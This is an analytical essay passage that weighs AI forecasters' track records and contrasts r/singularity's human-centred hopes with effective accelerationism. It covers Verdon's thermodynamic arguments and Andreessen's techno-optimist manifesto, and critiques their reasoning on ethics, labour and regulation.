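The optimists have predicted the pace of progress well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

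Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Skeptics had also mocked forecasts they disagreed with. The AI critic Gary Marcus called one by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was one of the few people who saw the progress in mathematics coming.

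This record is strong evidence against claims that AI was useless or about to stall, but it covers only 18 months. Someone who always guessed "faster" over that period would have looked wise without knowing anything, and would do badly if progress slowed. Todd also didn't score r/singularity's members, and it is too early to judge many of their hopes, such as full-dive virtual reality. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, so progress toward a post-scarcity economy is hard to see in the statistics so far.

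The doomers did well in the same test. Todd ranks *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which one of the two endings is human extinction, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, gave a lower estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised that to about 75% in July. Even at 65%, a simple extrapolation has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. r/singularity's optimists hope for dates like these, though many of them would call the people forecasting them doomers.

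Many of the people accelerationists mock doubt that the results of AI will be good, and being right about the speed of progress doesn't show that they will be. Faster progress arguably strengthens the decels' case, because it leaves less time for safety research and for governments to decide who should own the machines. The illustrator's complaint would be just as strong if AGI were a century away.

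## How does this culture differ from e/acc on X?

Followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") use the same insults as r/singularity and are also impatient for AI. But e/acc's founders justify this impatience with an argument from physics that gives humans no special place, while r/singularity's optimists mostly talk about what people alive today would gain.

### How e/acc began

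In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* quotes several replies asking what e/acc was. Jezos later admitted the announcement was partly a "shitpost". The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has worked hard to prevent an AI catastrophe.

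Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon said he felt watched at work, so he picked a name that would make people think he was at Amazon. He said he met bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder of e/acc, and several others in Twitter's live audio rooms, and that they wrote up their ideas after one of the longer conversations.

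The founders took the idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence from Nick Land, a British philosopher who has written since the 1990s that capitalism remakes society by itself and may leave people behind. Verdon told Hsu that he is still "Landian" in this sense. Some readers of the older accelerationist philosophy were unimpressed. In *Effective Accelerationism*, XG (2023) called the movement "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism".

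E/acc was more popular with investors than r/singularity was. Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm a16z, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup program Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their profiles. According to The New Atlantis, many of the people drawn to the movement didn't work on AI. They were tired of hearing that technology was dangerous and dismayed that people in their own industry had started to agree.

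### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and bayeslord wrote down the movement's principles during what Verdon remembers as his last two weeks of vacation before founding Extropic, a computer chip company. Their argument relies on the physics concepts of free energy, which is roughly energy that can still do useful work, and entropy, which measures how far energy has spread out into forms that can't.

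E/acc starts from a theory by the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with energy flowing through it can rearrange itself into shapes that absorb and release more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Living things are good at this and copy themselves, so evolution is a special case of the same process. Intelligence works faster, because an animal that notices patterns can find food without waiting for its species to evolve.

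Jezos and bayeslord then extend the idea to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms" made of many people. They argue that markets tend to direct resources to the ones that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too. They want people to help speed up the whole process, which they call following the "will of the universe", and to resist top-down control. In their view, regulators have only simple models of a chaotic system, information gets distorted on its way up to them, and a few corrupt leaders can ruin a hierarchy.

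The case against central control also uses a theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher, under which, roughly, average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of an economy is made up of firms that grow by 10% a year and the other half of firms that don't grow. The average growth rate is 5%, and it rises by about 0.25 percentage points a year as the growing firms take over. If every firm grew at 5%, the average would stay at 5%. On this view, regulation that makes firms more alike would slow progress.

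The word "exponentially" comes from real physics, but the physics supports less than the founders need. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cites a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together three related results. The relevant one, by Gavin Crooks, compares a process with the same process run backward:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(*W* / *kT*)

Here *W* is the work lost as heat, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. A process that wastes 10 *kT* of work is about 22,000 times more likely than its exact reversal, which helps explain why eggs don't unscramble. The formula doesn't compare two different possible futures. England's theory is meant to do that, but it needs further assumptions about the system, which nobody has shown to hold for stock markets or civilizations.

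### Is what the universe favors good?

Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't show that people should want what the universe favors. A commenter on the founders' essay imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. He spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. His explanation may be true, but it doesn't give her a reason to accept dying.

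Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon, speaking for someone who is attached to their "ape body" and doesn't care how impressive its replacement would be. Verdon compared such critics to people yelling at Galileo for moving the Earth from the center of the universe. But Galileo was correcting a factual mistake, and a mother who wants her children to outlive her rather than make way for something cleverer hasn't made one.

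Verdon also argued that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, so it would be better to measure survival directly. He prefers to judge civilizations by the Kardashev scale, which ranks them by energy use. In a common version, the score is (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10, where *P* is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives it a score of 0.73, and would need about 500 times as much power to reach 1. Energy use is easier to measure than happiness, but pain matters to people even when it signals no danger, which is why dentists use anesthetic for harmless procedures.

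His better reply is "accelerate or die," meaning that groups that slow down will lose to groups that don't. Someone who rejects the thermodynamic morality could still accept this as a prediction. They would then have a reason to fear falling behind, but not a reason to think the winners' future is good. That fear would also be less justified if the competitors could agree on limits.

Verdon is inconsistent about whether people can stop or steer progress. He told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop it, but he also warned that "doomers" might stifle it through a world government, and he said the world is "way more steerable than you think". If people can steer it, they need a reason to choose speed. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) makes a similar objection, accusing e/acc of subordinating human dignity to "a technological imperative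 framed as inevitable".

The argument about variety also has a gap. Hsu suggested that worried people would accept as much variety as possible if somebody reduced the chance of a disaster for humanity. Verdon answered that cutting off extreme outcomes would also cut off the breakthroughs. That may be true of clumsy rules, but a rule against one especially dangerous experiment leaves most experiments alone. Competition also works only if somebody survives to learn from the failures, as other startups do when one goes bankrupt. An experiment that kills everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

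### Andreessen's version

In October 2023, Andreessen gave the movement a much more human-centered text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Fortune (2023) called an "effective-accelerationist manifesto". It borrows Land's "techno-capital machine", in which markets and technology drive each other upward without end, but Andreessen (2023) insists that this machine works for people and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He wants at least 50 billion humans, on Earth and eventually on other planets.

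Parts of the manifesto would fit on r/singularity. Andreessen expects cheap intelligence and energy to make physical goods "as cheap as pencils". He wants to fulfill Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns". He also thinks slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". This is a blunter version of the forum's argument for hurrying, and it has the same weakness, since a delay that prevented a catastrophe would save lives.

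Many r/singularity members expect jobs to disappear and want a UBI to replace wages, but Andreessen thinks a UBI would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He believes job growth can continue forever because human wants are infinite. He also argues that a free market keeps employment high at any level of technology because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her assistant still hires the assistant, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing.

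Comparative advantage implies that people would have something to sell, but it doesn't determine the price. If a robot can do the assistant's job for a dollar an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. But that figure describes past technologies, whose customers mostly had wages to spend, so it doesn't show who would benefit if AI made most labor nearly worthless, the case that worries the forum's UBI supporters.

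### The two cultures compared

Several of the contrasts below compare e/acc's founding texts, which can be quoted, with an impression of r/singularity drawn from a short statement by its moderators and a huge number of threads.

| | r/singularity | e/acc | What the contrast rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should benefit | Humanity | Intelligence in any form (Verdon); people (Andreessen) | Written statements by both |
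| Human bodies and lives | Hope of living far longer | No special loyalty to biology | Threads; the founders' text |
| Income if jobs disappear | UBI or shared ownership | Markets and private ownership | Threads; a manifesto and an interview |
| Who sets the tone | Anonymous voters and moderators | Founders and well-known supporters | How the sites work; reporting |
| Investors and politics | No documented links | Open support from investors | A lack of reports; public profiles and interviews |

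The best-documented difference is over who benefits. The forum's moderators wrote in 2024 that the singularity should benefit humanity. Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc, "in contrast to transhumanism", has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon's part of the movement calls itself "post-humanist" and thinks intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars.

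Many transhumanists might also happily move into a machine, but they would want to survive the move, whereas the founders mainly want intelligence to survive, whoever it belongs to. The founders assume that this intelligence will at least be conscious, since they expect unconscious "zombie" intelligences to lose out in evolution, but they offer no evidence for this. If unconscious machines turned out to be more efficient, following the will of the universe could lead to a great civilization with nobody to experience it.

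Critics accuse Verdon of being content with human extinction. He told Hsu that he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" for people and machines, and he hopes AI will help people redesign their own genes. He also said he was "at peace" with every path he could foresee, including machines with no connection to humans. But a critic reported in late 2023 that surveys had found that only about 15% of people with "e/acc" in their profiles held the position attributed to him.

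Verdon is also less interested in full-dive virtual reality and longevity, two of r/singularity's favorite hopes. He mentioned virtual reality alongside drugs, slot machines and TikTok as examples of where the pursuit of pleasure leads. He favors longer lives but doesn't need to live forever, and he argued that people would already be immortal if that were best for evolution. This argument is weak because most wild animals die before they get old, so natural selection has had little chance to remove the diseases of old age.

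The two sites also reward different behavior. On Reddit, downvotes usually bury a post that provokes most of the forum. Verdon told Hsu that Twitter's algorithm used to reward any reaction, including furious disagreement. So he invented an extreme character, took the position furthest from the prevailing view, and found that 100 short posts a day reached far more people than one careful one. Studio Dirt notes that e/acc "calls itself a leaderless movement", but Jezos is its most recognizable figure and had more than 67,000 followers by the time Forbes named him. These incentives, rather than beliefs, may explain some of the difference in tone between the two cultures.

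E/acc's politics are less clear than its investors suggest. In an informal Twitter poll cited by The New Atlantis, followers split roughly evenly between left and right. By 2026, Verdon described himself as aligned with the Trump administration because he liked its light regulation of AI. He speaks only for himself, but he has access to investors and wants to influence policy. Nobody appears to have documented similar access or ambitions on r/singularity, where members discuss what executives say but have no obvious way to influence them.

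### Where they overlap

Both cultures look forward to a singularity but describe it differently. The founders of e/acc call theirs a "technocapital singularity", the limit toward which markets and technology are heading. Verdon has since compared it to the edge of a black hole, which looks like a break in space to someone hovering outside, though a person falling in would cross it smoothly. If so, people living through the singularity might never notice the moment of change.

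Some members of both cultures distrust attempts to stop AI for similar reasons. Verdon thinks the United States and China would secretly keep developing AI if they agreed to a pause, and r/singularity's PhilosophusFuturum made nearly the same prediction about a ban. Neither argument rules out safety research. Bayeslord has called "reliability engineering" valuable and objected to claims that e/acc opposes work on AI alignment.

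Both also fear that a few people will control everything. The r/singularity member who worried about 20 people owning everything wanted collective ownership. Verdon opposes any single dominant AI and wants everyone to own a computer and a personal AI, protected by something like a "Second Amendment for AI compute". A personal AI would protect its owner's privacy and independence better than a monthly payment would, but it wouldn't do much about income if other people owned the data centers and robot factories that made most of the profits.

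Some people probably belong to both cultures, but there is no count of them. In a 2026 online discussion about e/acc, one participant described a small group of followers as transhumanists who want AI quickly so that transhumanism arrives sooner. Another said the movement wants speed mainly to save people from disease and scarcity. Either description could also apply to r/singularity. The founders' statement that e/acc differs from transhumanism therefore reflects their own views but doesn't reliably describe individual followers.

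### Is e/acc still alive?

People in the same discussion disagreed about whether the movement still existed. One called it "a brief meme, which died", and pointed out that the large London meetups had stopped, although smaller ones continued under other names. Another thought it had faded because followers had nothing to do except post. The person who started the discussion suspected e/acc had never amounted to much, and that journalists kept it going because they needed a colorful opponent for the AI safety movement.

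Others replied that people still held e/acc opinions after the label fell out of use. One participant, who said Jezos had inspired them, knew many e/acc people on X who didn't always use the name, and described a decentralized group with very different beliefs. Another thought plenty of people in technology would qualify if you asked them about their views. Most participants seemed to be critics of e/acc, and nobody offered a count, so the London meetups are about the most concrete evidence in the discussion.

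The label and the ideas can easily fare differently. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast about the manifesto, so the firm evidently still wanted people to hear the manifesto's argument. Verdon was planning academic papers on his physics framework with researchers connected to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He also told Hsu that founders in San Francisco tend to favor e/acc, while doomers dominate across the bay in Berkeley.

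Verdon said of the fight over regulation, "we won, right? At least for now", and added that the pendulum might be swinging back. The government's approach to AI suited him, but that doesn't show that e/acc caused it. Investors had their own financial reasons to oppose regulation, and politicians who worried about China had a reason to want AI developed quickly, regardless of e/acc.
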